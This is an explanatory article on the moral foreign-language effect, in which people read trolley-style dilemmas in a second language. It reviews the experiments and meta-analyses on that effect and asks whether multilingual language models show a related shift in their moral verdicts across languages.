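# The language of a moral dilemma: the human foreign-language effect and the verdicts of multilingual models

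## Moral dilemmas, second languages and multilingual models

People are more willing to harm one person to save several when they read about the choice in a foreign language, which psychologists call the moral foreign-language effect. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also change some of their answers to moral dilemmas when the language of the dilemma changes. It is unclear whether the two effects are related. The answer matters for how these models are built, because developers train them partly on people's judgments of which answers are better, and some of those people may be judging in a foreign language.

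In one moral dilemma, five people will die under a runaway trolley unless someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge to block its path. A native Spanish speaker who learned English in class might refuse to push him when she reads the story in Spanish but agree when she reads it in English. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) found that 18 percent of participants chose to push the man when they read in their native language, and 44 percent when they read in a foreign one.

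A language model's moral verdict can also change with the language of the dilemma. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives a lower-stakes example. Wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. The model's answer condemned the parents when the story was in English but supported them when it was in a standard Chinese translation.

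On the face of it, changing the language of the dilemma should not change the student's verdict or the model's, where a verdict is the answer itself (push or do not push) and not the reasons given for it. The number of people on the track is the same in Spanish and in English. A student who understands the English page knows everything she would have learned from the Spanish one, and a model that can translate the page without error seems to be in much the same position.

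### The switch and the footbridge

Much of the human evidence comes from two versions of the trolley problem, a set of thought experiments that goes back to the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley.

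Either way one person dies and five live, yet people answer the two cases differently. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, gathered responses from 70,000 visitors to a website available in ten languages. Averaged over countries, 81 percent accepted diverting the trolley and 51 percent accepted pushing the man. In a third "loop" version, the trolley goes onto a side track, where the body of the one worker there stops it from reaching the five, and 72 percent accepted this. In every country in the data, acceptance was highest for diverting the trolley, lower for the loop and lowest for pushing the man.

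Two features of the cases help to explain the difference. At the switch, the one death is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. On the footbridge, the plan requires the man's body, so his death is the means of saving the others. Pushing him also takes physical force against a person, which pulling a lever does not.

The order of the dilemmas by acceptance is far steadier than the acceptance rates themselves. Half of the website's visitors would accept the push, compared with fewer than one in five of the people who read the dilemma in their native language for Costa and colleagues. The rise in acceptance of this kind of sacrifice over the decades cannot explain the gap, since Costa and colleagues mostly tested students in their early twenties. Self-selection may explain part of it, since Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their sample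 were young, college-educated men. The website's visitors also judged what "the man in blue" should do, while Costa and colleagues asked participants to imagine standing on the bridge themselves. Answers vary by country too, and respondents in the United States are much readier to accept sacrifice than those in China or Japan. A single percentage therefore means little. To isolate the effect of language, a researcher has to give comparable people the same text in different languages.

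### "Utilitarian" and "deontological" answers

Psychologists usually call the decision to sacrifice one person to save several "utilitarian" and the refusal "deontological". Both terms come from moral philosophy, where utilitarianism is the theory that we should always do whatever produces the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. Deontological theories hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they would lead to a better outcome. Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain in *Beyond Trolleyology* that the labels mean only that an answer is *characteristically* utilitarian or deontological, meaning that it maximizes wellbeing for the larger number or conforms to a moral norm.

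Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that being willing to push the man does not show that someone is a utilitarian or even leans that way. Ordinary morality already gives weight to numbers. Most people accept triage in an emergency, and very few agree with Kant that one must not lie even to prevent a murder. Utilitarianism differs because it demands the best possible outcome every time and allows no favoritism toward oneself, one's children or one's country, and the footbridge dilemma tests neither demand. The history of the trolley cases supports this argument. Foot and Thomson assumed that utilitarianism was false, and their cases were a puzzle for people who already believed in moral constraints.

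Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, gave 194 Americans four dilemmas, including the footbridge, and several questionnaires. Participants who endorsed sacrifice more often scored somewhat higher on a psychopathy scale (a correlation of 0.29, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one). They were also more lenient about business misconduct such as padding an expense account (0.25). Both correlations are modest, and they don't show that everyone who endorses sacrifice has psychopathic traits. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* reports either no relation or a negative one between accepting sacrifice and impartial concern for others, which the researchers measured by, for example, willingness to give money to people in poor countries. One would expect a positive relation if the people who accept sacrifice were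 real utilitarians.

People can give the same answer to a dilemma for different reasons. Someone may push the man because she cares a lot about the five, or because she minds killing less than other people do. Gawronski and Ng add that the sacrificial option nearly always requires action, so a person who simply dislikes intervening will look like a deontologist. They suggest a variant in which the man is already falling off the bridge, the bystander could grab his arm, and letting him fall would save the five. A person who prefers to do nothing now gives the "utilitarian" answer, though her principles haven't changed. The foreign-language effect is ambiguous in the same way. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023), in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, ask whether a foreign language weakens people's concern about causing harm or strengthens their concern about outcomes. "Sacrificial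 choice" is a more neutral name than "utilitarian choice" for the decision to harm one person to save more, because it leaves that question open.

Research on models can use "utilitarianism" even more broadly. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tests models on dilemmas in 107 languages. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must hit one of two groups. The paper uses "utilitarianism" to mean a preference for sparing the larger group. None of these dilemmas involves using a person's body to stop the car, so a model that scores high on this measure might still refuse to push the man off the bridge.

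### First and foreign languages

A first language (L1) is the one a person acquired in childhood and usually knows best. A foreign language (L2) is one they learned later, often at school. "Second language" means the same as "foreign language" here.

The definitions of a foreign-language speaker cover people with very different experience of the language, from classroom learners to an engineer who moved abroad at twenty and has worked in English ever since. Costa and colleagues tested classroom learners, none of whom had grown up speaking the foreign language at home. In their larger experiment, the Spanish speakers had started English at about eight on average and the English speakers had started Spanish at twelve. Neither group had spent more than about three months, on average, in a country where people speak the language.

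Proficiency, meaning how well someone understands and uses a language, varies just as much, and these experiments measured it by asking participants to rate themselves. Costa and colleagues asked about reading, writing, speaking and listening, while *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* combines self-ratings for reading and understanding into a score out of ten. Self-ratings are quick to collect but rough, because a modest student and a confident one may rate the same level of English differently.

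The setting in which people learn a language may matter as much as their skill in it. Children hear their first language from parents who comfort and scold them, whereas learning a language at school involves vocabulary lists. Scientific American's *How Morality Changes in a Foreign Language* describes an experiment by Catherine Harris and her colleagues on native Turkish speakers who had learned English late. Reprimands such as "Shame on you!" produced strong skin responses, a sign of emotional arousal, in Turkish but only mild ones in English. Some participants reported hearing the Turkish phrases in the voices of relatives.

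For some people, the line between a first and a foreign language is not clear. A child of immigrants may speak one language from birth and another from nursery school, and end up stronger in the second. *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* reports that, among people bilingual from early on, the dominant language (the one a person is stronger in) makes a difference to their answers.

### How one model comes to handle many languages

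A multilingual model is a single network that handles several languages. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text to predict what comes next. If the collection includes Spanish and Tamil, the network learns to continue text in those languages with the same parameters it uses for English.

The amounts are very unequal. English was the content language of 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish with 6.0 percent and German with 5.9, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Developers choose their own mixture from what is available and seldom publish it in detail. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates these mixtures by having models generate random text and counting the languages in it, assuming that the output resembles the training data. The estimates lean heavily toward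 English. There are exceptions. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) puts the non-English share at about 5 percent for one English-centered model but at 40 to 50 percent for Qwen2.5, a Chinese model. The gaps among the other languages can be larger still. The training mixture that researchers built for *TokEval* (2026) to resemble real datasets contains 266 times as much Russian as Tamil.

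Models perform worse in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. *M-GATE* (2026) tested translation into 29 languages and found that quality correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Maltese scored about 0.74, far higher than its tiny share would predict, so the amount of text is not the only factor.

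More English in the training data does not necessarily weaken a model's other languages. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a small model's performance in other languages held roughly steady until English made up about 40 percent of a fixed amount of text. Adding English without removing other text did little harm. For Fijian, the shortage of Fijian text seems to be a bigger problem than the abundance of English. An odd verdict on a moral dilemma in a low-resource language may therefore reflect only the model's poor comprehension of that language.

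A network trained only to predict text is a poor assistant, so developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and their recorded choices are called preference data. A reward model is a separate model trained on this data to score answers. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

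English can dominate here as well. In the English-centered model with about 5 percent non-English text, only about 3 percent of the example answers were multilingual. People's choices between answers also shape the model's values, whether or not anyone wrote those values down. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer those that oppose pushing the man, such answers will score higher, and the finished model will give them more often.

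### Moral foundations as a coding scheme

A verdict alone does not show which considerations went with it, so several studies of models use terms from moral foundations theory. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004, suggesting that people in all cultures share a handful of basic moral concerns but weigh them differently. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to argue that fairness is two concerns, equality and proportionality. Someone can want rewards to follow effort and still want to reduce inequality. The short definitions below follow that paper and *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026).

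| Foundation | Concern |
|---|---|
| Care | Protecting others from suffering |
| Equality | Equal treatment, equal say, equal shares |
| Proportionality | Rewards and punishments that match effort, merit or guilt |
| Loyalty | Allegiance to one's group |
| Authority | Respect for hierarchy and rules |
| Purity | Maintaining sanctity and avoiding contamination |

In the paternity-test story, a coder might mark care, because a pregnant woman in recovery needs help, and loyalty, because the parents are protecting their son. Li and colleagues had five language models score every dilemma on the six foundations and checked which scores were associated with harsher verdicts. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, used the older list of five foundations. They scored the models' written reasoning sentence by sentence, using a dictionary that rates how strongly each word signals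 a foundation. Their dictionaries for other languages are translated from an English one, so they may retain some English associations.

Both methods describe texts, so frequent mentions of loyalty in a model's answers do not show that the model is loyal. Li and colleagues state that their scores do not measure the kind of traits psychologists look for in people.

### Three candidate explanations

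Three explanations could account for the shifts in models, and more than one may be correct. The cultural explanation is that a question in Chinese brings out values the model learned from text by Chinese speakers, and a question in English brings out those of English speakers. The second is that translation changed the wording, tone or meaning of the dilemma, so the model was answering a slightly different question. The third is that models have a counterpart of the human effect, so that a language in which a model has had less training shifts its verdicts much as a foreign language shifts a person's.

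## How much a foreign language changes people's verdicts

The moral foreign-language effect is the difference in how often people accept the sacrificial choice in a dilemma when they read it in a foreign language rather than their first. To measure it, researchers recruit people who share a first language and have learned the same foreign one, then give the dilemma to some in the first language and to the rest in the foreign one. If 20 percent of the first-language readers would make the sacrificial choice and 33 percent of the foreign-language readers would, the effect is 13 percentage points. Each participant normally takes part in only one language, so the studies compare groups and don't observe whether any individual's verdict changes.

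The typical experiment, as *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026) explains, recruits people who share a native language and randomly assigns them to read in that language or a foreign one, so cultural differences between the readers cannot explain the gap in their verdicts. Even then, a language might bring its speakers' norms to mind, or some readers might not understand the text. Experimenters have to rule out both before attributing the gap to the language being foreign.

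### The two experiments of Costa and colleagues

Costa and colleagues first tested only the footbridge dilemma. They gave 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel a written scenario with a cartoon of the scene, and randomly assigned each person to read it in their first language or a foreign one. They translated the materials from English and back again to check that the versions matched. Overall, 20 percent of the first-language readers said they would push the man, compared with 33 percent of the foreign-language readers. In the second experiment, 725 students answered both the footbridge and the switch dilemma, without pictures.

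| Experiment | First language | Foreign language | Participants | Would push (first language) | Would push (foreign language) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Korean | English | 80 | 0% | 7.5% |
| 1 | English | Spanish | 112 | 28% | 44% |
| 1 | English | French | 107 | 20% | 33% |
| 1 | English or Spanish | Hebrew | 18 | 10% | 75% |
| 2 | English | Spanish | 328 | 18% | 40% |
| 2 | Spanish | English | 397 | 19% | 47% |

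Acceptance was higher in the foreign language in every group, though the Hebrew row deserves little weight because it covers only 18 people. Its percentages represent 1 of 10 people who read in their native language and 6 of 8 who read in the foreign one. Without that group, acceptance in the first experiment was 21 percent in the native language and 31 percent in the foreign language.

In the second experiment, everyone in a classroom read in the same language, so some of the gap could come from differences between classes. Costa and colleagues' significance test treats the 725 students as independent, which can make the result look more certain than it is.

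### "Foreign" or "Spanish"?

Costa and colleagues' second experiment tested whether Spanish itself encourages sacrifice, since Spanish-speaking societies tend to be more collectivist than English-speaking ones. Testing only English speakers could not rule this out, because Spanish was always their foreign language, so the experiment also included Spanish speakers whose foreign language was English. If Spanish were responsible, both groups should choose to push more often in Spanish. The English speakers did, but the Spanish speakers chose to push far more often in English.

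Acceptance varies more with whether the language is foreign to the reader than with whether it is Spanish or English. Averaged across the two languages, acceptance is 43.5 percent in a foreign language and 18.5 percent in the reader's own, a difference of 25 points. Averaged across native and foreign readers, it is 29.5 percent in Spanish and 32.5 percent in English, a difference of 3 points.

### Could the readers have misunderstood?

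People who struggle with a text may guess, which pulls any acceptance rate toward 50 percent. Few people accept the sacrifice in the footbridge dilemma, so guessing would raise the rate there, just as a foreign-language effect would. The switch dilemma can be used to check for guessing, because most people accept that sacrifice and guessing would lower the rate.

Guessing is unlikely to explain the difference. To raise acceptance of the push from 18 to 44 percent, about four in five foreign-language readers would have had to answer at random. That much guessing would also have lowered acceptance of the switch from 81 percent to about 56, but it was 80 percent.

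Costa and colleagues also excluded anyone who rated their own understanding of a problem below 50 percent, and the remaining participants' average rating was around 85 percent. Some participants also took a three-question reasoning test, and 60 percent of those working in the foreign language solved at least one question, compared with 47 percent of those working in their first language. Poor overall comprehension does not fit these results, although participants could still have missed a detail specific to the footbridge story.

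Using a foreign language made little difference to verdicts on the switch dilemma, possibly because it matters only when the sacrifice is emotionally difficult. But Costa and colleagues point out that when four in five people already accept the sacrifice, there may be little room for acceptance to rise.

### The average over many experiments

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) pooled 97 results from 19 papers with 9,672 participants in a meta-analysis, *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*. Some experiments asked for a yes or no and others for a rating, so Zhu and colleagues expressed the results in a common unit, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

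For yes-or-no answers, *g* is easy to approximate. Let F be the share of foreign-language readers who accept the sacrifice and N the share of first-language readers who do. Then, leaving aside a small correction for sample size:

g ≈ (F − N) / √{[F(1 − F) + N(1 − N)] / 2}

This gives 0.26 divided by 0.44, or about 0.59, for the footbridge dilemma in Costa and colleagues' second experiment. Zhu and colleagues list it as 0.585.

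Across all the experiments, Zhu and colleagues found an average *g* of 0.23. The average was 0.32 for personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, where the participant must use direct force on the victim, and 0.11 for impersonal ones such as the switch. Applied in reverse, the formula implies that a *g* of 0.32 would raise acceptance of a personal sacrifice from 20 percent to about 34, and a *g* of 0.11 would raise acceptance of an impersonal one from 80 percent to about 84. The 13-point rise in Costa and colleagues' first experiment is therefore close to the typical size for a personal dilemma, and the 26-point rise in their second is nearly twice that size.

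Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that a foreign language has no effect in impersonal dilemmas seems too strong, because their 95 percent confidence interval for the average effect, 0.03 to 0.20, excludes zero. In these dilemmas, *g* was 0.05 when participants answered yes or no and 0.27 when they used a scale with more points. A foreign language may therefore make people somewhat more comfortable with pulling the lever without changing many answers from no to yes.

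The table of included results also counts Costa and colleagues' second experiment three times for each dilemma: once for all 725 students and once for each of the two language groups. This probably raises the average for personal dilemmas slightly, because the experiment's footbridge effect is unusually large, although Zhu and colleagues used a statistical method that allows for related results.

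Other meta-analyses broadly agree. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) included 38 experiments on moral decisions and found that a foreign language made people more willing to accept harm for a better outcome. *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral* (Białek, Milczarski and colleagues, 2025) reports Circi and colleagues' estimate as a *g* of 0.22. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) looked only at two-option answers and confirmed the effect for personal dilemmas. The meta-analyses share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if each had used separate evidence.

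A fourth meta-analysis combined moral dilemmas with choices about risk, in 91 experiments with 13,886 participants. The odds of making the sacrificial choice in a dilemma, or the less biased choice in a risk problem, were 1.34 times as high in a foreign language. If 20 percent of people accepted a sacrifice in their first language, about 25 percent would accept it in a foreign one. Zhu and colleagues found a significant difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas, but this meta-analysis did not.

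The same analysis estimated the probable range of results for a new, similar experiment. Starting again from 20 percent, acceptance in the foreign language could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percent. The individual results in Zhu and colleagues' table vary just as widely. For personal dilemmas, *g* ranges from −0.82, a large effect opposite to the expected direction, to 1.18. The average is fairly well established, but it doesn't reliably predict how a particular group will respond to a particular dilemma.

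### Are the null results missing?

Journals may be more likely to publish an experiment that finds an effect than one that finds nothing, which would make the average of published results too high. A common check is to compare small experiments with large ones. Small experiments are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If only the high results appear, the low ones may not have been published.

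In the meta-analysis of 91 experiments, the least precise ones tended to find large effects, and no imprecise experiments found a null or reversed effect. But Egger's test, a formal test for this imbalance, was not significant. The paper suggests that real differences between the experiments may explain the pattern.

Zhu and colleagues included three Chinese master's theses, which do not have to pass a journal's selection. The theses contain some of the largest effects in the collection and several near or below zero. Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, checked three papers that had not been peer reviewed and found one relevant. That paper reported no effect in highly proficient speakers and a nonsignificant tendency toward one in less proficient speakers. The published literature contains many null results, so publication bias is unlikely to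 have created the whole effect, but it could have inflated the average.

### Proficiency

If a foreign language changes verdicts because it is foreign, the change should shrink as people master the language. Costa and colleagues compared students who rated their foreign-language skills above average with those who rated them below. Acceptance of the push rose by 20 points in the more proficient group and 32 in the less proficient one. They made this comparison after the fact, so it is more a reason for further study than a firm result.

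Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues reviewed 57 experiments from 11 articles. They converted each sample's average self-rated proficiency into a percentage of the rating scale and counted 70 percent or more as high. For personal dilemmas, the effect was significant in about 85 percent of the experiments with lower-proficiency samples but only half of those with high-proficiency samples. For impersonal dilemmas, it was mostly absent at both levels.

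Counting significant results is crude because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Half of the experiments with highly proficient participants found no significant effect, but this does not mean the effect is half as large for them. The experiments also come from few research groups, and 86 percent measured proficiency only by asking participants how proficient they were.

The meta-analyses disagree on whether proficiency matters. Stankovic and colleagues found a weaker foreign-language effect in personal dilemmas among people who rated their reading higher, whereas Circi and colleagues found that proficiency made no difference. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues suspect that the lack of a difference reflects low statistical power and differences in how experimenters measure proficiency. The skill measured may also matter, because most of these dilemmas are presented in writing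 and someone who speaks French haltingly may read it well.

On balance, proficiency probably weakens the effect, but its influence is difficult to isolate. According to Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues, Alexandra Dylman and Marie-France Champoux-Larsson found an effect on the footbridge dilemma when Swedes read it in French but not when they read it in English. The English readers rated their proficiency much higher, but English is also a far larger part of life in Sweden than French is, so skill may not be the only difference between the two groups.

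### Languages learned at home

*Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* tested 86 university students in Singapore who had all started learning both English and Mandarin before the age of three. Each student read five pairs of dilemmas, with a personal and an impersonal version in each pair, in either English or Mandarin. They rated on a seven-point scale whether they would go through with the sacrifice.

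On average, the students answered alike in English and Mandarin, but those more dominant in the language of the test distinguished more sharply between the personal and impersonal versions. This fits the foreign-language effect, in which acceptance of the push moves closer to acceptance of the switch. It suggests that using a weaker language can affect verdicts even when that language isn't foreign.

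In some experiments, Italy's regional languages have had a similar effect, even though they aren't foreign to their speakers. Many people in northeastern Italy learn Venetian in infancy and speak it with family and friends, while schools, churches and the media use Italian. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which people were readier to push the man when the dilemma was in Venetian or Bergamasque, another regional language. Zhu and colleagues list two footbridge experiments from that earlier work, with a *g* of 0.29 and 0.37, about the average for a foreign language.

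Peressotti and colleagues then compared Venetian with English, using Italians who knew one or the other. Both languages reduced the influence of moral rules on people's answers to a similar degree, and the reduction was larger in less proficient speakers. This time, participants took a short language test as well as rating their own proficiency. A language can produce the effect without being foreign or learned late, so "foreign-language effect" is a slightly misleading name.

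Białek and colleagues tested a language that people learn later but without formal lessons. They interviewed 103 native speakers of Chagga, a local language in Tanzania, and randomly assigned them to hear the questions in Chagga or in Swahili, the national language. In the stories, wildebeest are about to trample five people. A man saves them either by guiding the stampede toward one villager or by getting an unsuspecting person to make a noise that draws the animals toward that person.

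Participants judged the man after he had acted, on ten-point scales. In Swahili they rated him 1.15 points more moral and about one point braver. Białek and colleagues detected no difference in the increase between the two stories, but their sample was too small to reveal a modest one. They did not measure how well people knew Swahili, and nobody independently checked the interpreter's translations. They also did not include a man who refused to sacrifice anyone, so people may have been more lenient in Swahili toward the man whatever he did.

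An earlier experiment with the Hadza, also in Tanzania, found that willingness to sacrifice rose by 6.2 points. Białek and colleagues report a confidence interval of −0.45 to 12.8, which is compatible with no effect and with one close to the usual size.

### Related languages

Norwegian and Swedish are so similar that a speaker of one can often follow the other. Dylman and Champoux-Larsson found no foreign-language effect on the footbridge dilemma when Norwegians read it in Swedish or Swedes read it in Norwegian. They suggested that a closely related language might take on the emotional force of the reader's first language. Circi and colleagues' meta-analysis supports the idea that similarity matters, but Zhu and colleagues found almost the same average effect whether the two languages belonged to one family (0.23) or to different ones (0.21).

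Dylman and Samuel (2026), in *Does linguistic similarity matter in the foreign language effect in decision making*, tested the idea directly. In their first experiment, 104 participants living in Britain all read in English. Some were native speakers, some had a first language fairly close to English, such as Spanish or German, and some had a distant one, such as Japanese or Arabic. The three groups gave similar answers. We can learn little about similarity from this, because there was no foreign-language effect for similarity to change. The experiment used the switch dilemma, where the effect is small at best, and the non-native speakers had begun learning English at about eight and knew it very well.

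In the second experiment, 145 people read the footbridge dilemma in Swedish. Among native speakers, 14.3 percent would push the man, compared with 29.4 percent of non-native speakers. Non-native speakers whose first language is close to Swedish did not differ significantly from those whose first language is distant from it, but the distant group had only 21 people, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

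The 15-point gap is about what the meta-analyses would predict, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Dylman and Samuel recruited the native speakers at a university lecture in Sweden and the others through social media groups for foreigners living there. Everyone read in Swedish, so the study compared two different groups of people instead of randomly assigning participants to a language. Differences in culture, age or the experience of moving abroad could therefore account for some of the gap.

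### Listening, and other dilemmas

There is currently no good reason to think that the effect depends on whether people hear a dilemma or read it. Susanne Brouwer found that Dutch speakers who knew English well showed the effect when they listened to dilemmas but not when they read them, which was plausible because children first learn a language by ear. But Peressotti and colleagues report that another team reanalyzed Brouwer's data, repeated the experiment and could not reproduce the difference. Brouwer's later study also found no difference between listening and reading.

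The choice of dilemma matters more. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chinese speakers of English showed no effect across 22 personal dilemmas combined, but did show one on the footbridge dilemma. Some of the others were hardly dilemmas, such as killing one's grandmother because she refused to give a present. Polish speakers given 24 dilemmas in Polish or in one of four foreign languages also showed no overall difference in sacrificial choices.

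The best evidence for the effect therefore comes from the footbridge dilemma and similar cases, where a strong aversion to harming someone conflicts with an obvious benefit. In more varied sets of dilemmas, the effect can disappear. According to Białek and colleagues, this is because a foreign language weakens both the intuition against doing harm and the intuition in favor of saving more people, and the two changes can cancel out.

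## Why people judge differently in a foreign language

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the moral foreign-language effect. Using a foreign language may dull the emotion that holds people back from harming someone, or make it harder to recall rules they learned as children. It may make people think harder, or it may take so much effort that they fall back on the simplest argument, which is to count lives.

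Much of the debate starts from the dual-process model of moral judgment, which the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues proposed in 2001. According to this model, a quick emotional reaction makes us reluctant to push the man, while slower, more effortful reasoning leads us to conclude that five deaths are worse than one. The switch dilemma provokes a weaker emotional reaction, so people follow their reasoning more often. If the model is right, a foreign language could make people more willing to push either by weakening the reaction or by strengthening the reasoning, and the verdict alone would not show which had happened.

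### Weaker emotion

Costa and colleagues favored the idea that a foreign language creates emotional distance. On this account, people refuse to push the man because the thought upsets them, and it upsets them less in a language they learned in a classroom. The second claim has decent support, including the Turkish speakers whose skin responded only mildly to reprimands in English. If both claims are true, people should feel less distress when they read the footbridge dilemma in a foreign language, and this should account for the change in their verdicts.

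In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (2015), Janet Geipel and her colleagues tested this on 152 Chinese students, who read both trolley dilemmas in either Chinese or English. After judging each dilemma, the students rated how upset, worried and sad it had made them. In Chinese, 9.7 percent approved of the push, compared with 22.2 percent in English. About 57 percent approved of the switch in both languages. Average distress on a seven-point scale was 5.38 in Chinese and 4.88 in English, and the difference was about the same for both dilemmas.

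The students also rated how permissible the push was, and those ratings were 1.4 points higher in English. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference passes through a third factor, distress accounted for almost none of this gap (95 percent confidence interval: −0.09 to 0.11 of a point).

This counts against the emotion account but doesn't refute it. The students rated their feelings after they had decided, and someone who has just agreed to steer a trolley into a workman may feel worse than someone who has refused to push a man off a bridge. That could be why they reported more distress about the switch than about the footbridge, the reverse of what the dual-process model suggests. A rating of sadness may also miss a brief flinch at the thought of pushing. Kirova and colleagues cite a later study in which emotion helped explain the effect in highly emotional dilemmas.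 When using their first language, its participants justified their choices with more emotionally charged words and were more likely to refuse the sacrifice.

Weaker emotion also can't explain a finding about regional languages cited in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026). Venetian speakers were readier to accept sacrifice in Venetian than in Italian, even though their emotional reactions were as strong in Venetian. Using a foreign language can also make people anxious, so it doesn't dampen every feeling.

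In *Revisiting the moral foreign language effect*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the effect depends on how distressing a person finds the dilemmas. They gave 14 dilemmas to 255 Chinese speakers of English and found that distress made no difference to the gap between the languages. But there was hardly a gap to change, since participants accepted 57.1 percent of the sacrifices in English and 55.3 percent in Chinese. The study is therefore more another failure to find the effect than a test of its cause.

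### Rules learned in childhood

Geipel and her colleagues proposed a different explanation. Children learn many moral rules as prohibitions in their first language, and people recall memories more easily in the language in which they formed them. Someone who learned a rule such as "don't push people" in Chinese may therefore recall it less readily in English.

This account predicts an effect wherever an action breaks a familiar rule, whether or not the situation is very emotional. It also explains why the switch dilemma shows little effect, since people don't grow up with a rule against flipping switches. But killing the workman on the side track breaks a rule too, so this explanation works only if people are slower to see flipping the switch as killing.

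Geipel and colleagues based the norm account on the results of an experiment, so those results are not an independent test of it. The experiment was designed to test whether the effect is limited to personal dilemmas such as the footbridge. In it, 72 German speakers read several dilemmas in German or English. In one dilemma, a person short of money finds a rich stranger's wallet and considers keeping the cash. In another, soldiers will find and kill a group of villagers unless a parent smothers a crying baby. Participants rated each action from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory).

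| Dilemma | Average rating in German | Average rating in English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 1.53 | 2.04 | 0.51 |
| Lost wallet | 1.90 | 2.42 | 0.52 |
| Crying baby | 2.18 | 2.63 | 0.45 |
| Switch | 3.67 | 3.87 | 0.20 |

Keeping the money in the wallet dilemma saves nobody, so greater concern for saving more people can't explain why people approve of it more in English. The dilemma isn't especially emotional either. A natural explanation is that the rule against stealing influences them less in English.

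The crying baby dilemma is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Smothering a child breaks one of the strongest rules there is, yet the difference between languages was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that the baby's death seemed unavoidable, because the soldiers would kill it anyway. But the rise for the baby was nearly as large as the rise for the wallet, and an overall test found no evidence that the effect of language varied between dilemmas. With 72 participants, it makes little sense to build a theory on one difference being significant and the other not.

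Other evidence is more indirect. People condemn everyday offenses such as jumping a queue or cheating in an exam less harshly in a foreign language, even when the instructions say that the characters are compatriots and the events take place at home. These instructions help rule out the explanation that people reading in English imagine foreigners in a distant country.

Venetian is a problem for this account too, since many of its speakers probably first heard such prohibitions in Venetian. The account might still work if they learned most of their moral rules later, in Italian, but then it would no longer be about the language of early childhood.

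### More deliberation

Reading in a foreign language takes effort, and effort may make people slow down and think. According to the dual-process model, people who deliberate more give more weight to the number of lives. If this explains the effect, foreign-language readers should take longer and show more concern for outcomes. Making people deliberate in their first language should produce the same change in verdicts.

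Hu and colleagues tested how a foreign language affects the speed and confidence of moral judgments. Their study was a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the plan before they collected data. In the first of two experiments, 150 native English speakers in the United States who also spoke Spanish read 24 dilemmas in one of the two languages. For each dilemma, they gave the first answer that came to mind and rated how certain they felt. Then they saw the dilemma again and could take as long as they liked to give a final answer.

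Participants took an average of 16.6 seconds on the second reading in Spanish, compared with 9.0 in English. In Spanish they also felt less certain of their first answer, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and the odds that they would change it were 2.2 times as high. But they were no more willing to accept the sacrifice. The estimated odds of acceptance in Spanish were 0.98 times those in English, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 1.38. The interval excludes the ratio of 1.64 that Hu and colleagues had expected from Stankovic and colleagues' meta-analysis, but it does not rule out a smaller effect.

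In the second experiment, 121 participants judged a different set of dilemmas and again decided more slowly in Spanish, taking 32 seconds to give a first answer compared with 20 in English. This time, certainty and changes of mind did not clearly differ between the languages. The participants assigned to Spanish happened to rate their Spanish more highly than those assigned to English did, which may have hidden a difference.

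Hu and colleagues interpret their results to mean that a foreign language makes thinking less fluent, which can make people doubt their first answer and reconsider it. But part of the extra time people take in a foreign language must be reading time, and their measure can't separate reading from reconsidering. Someone who spends 12 more seconds on a page of Spanish may be weighing five lives against one or still working out what the text says.

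A 2024 meta-analysis tested more directly whether deliberation changes verdicts. It combined 68 studies, with 14,003 participants, in which researchers tried to increase or reduce deliberation. Some told participants to think carefully. Others gave them little time, tired them out beforehand or made them memorize a pattern of dots while they judged. Deliberation raised acceptance of sacrifice by a *g* of only 0.06, which was not quite statistically significant.

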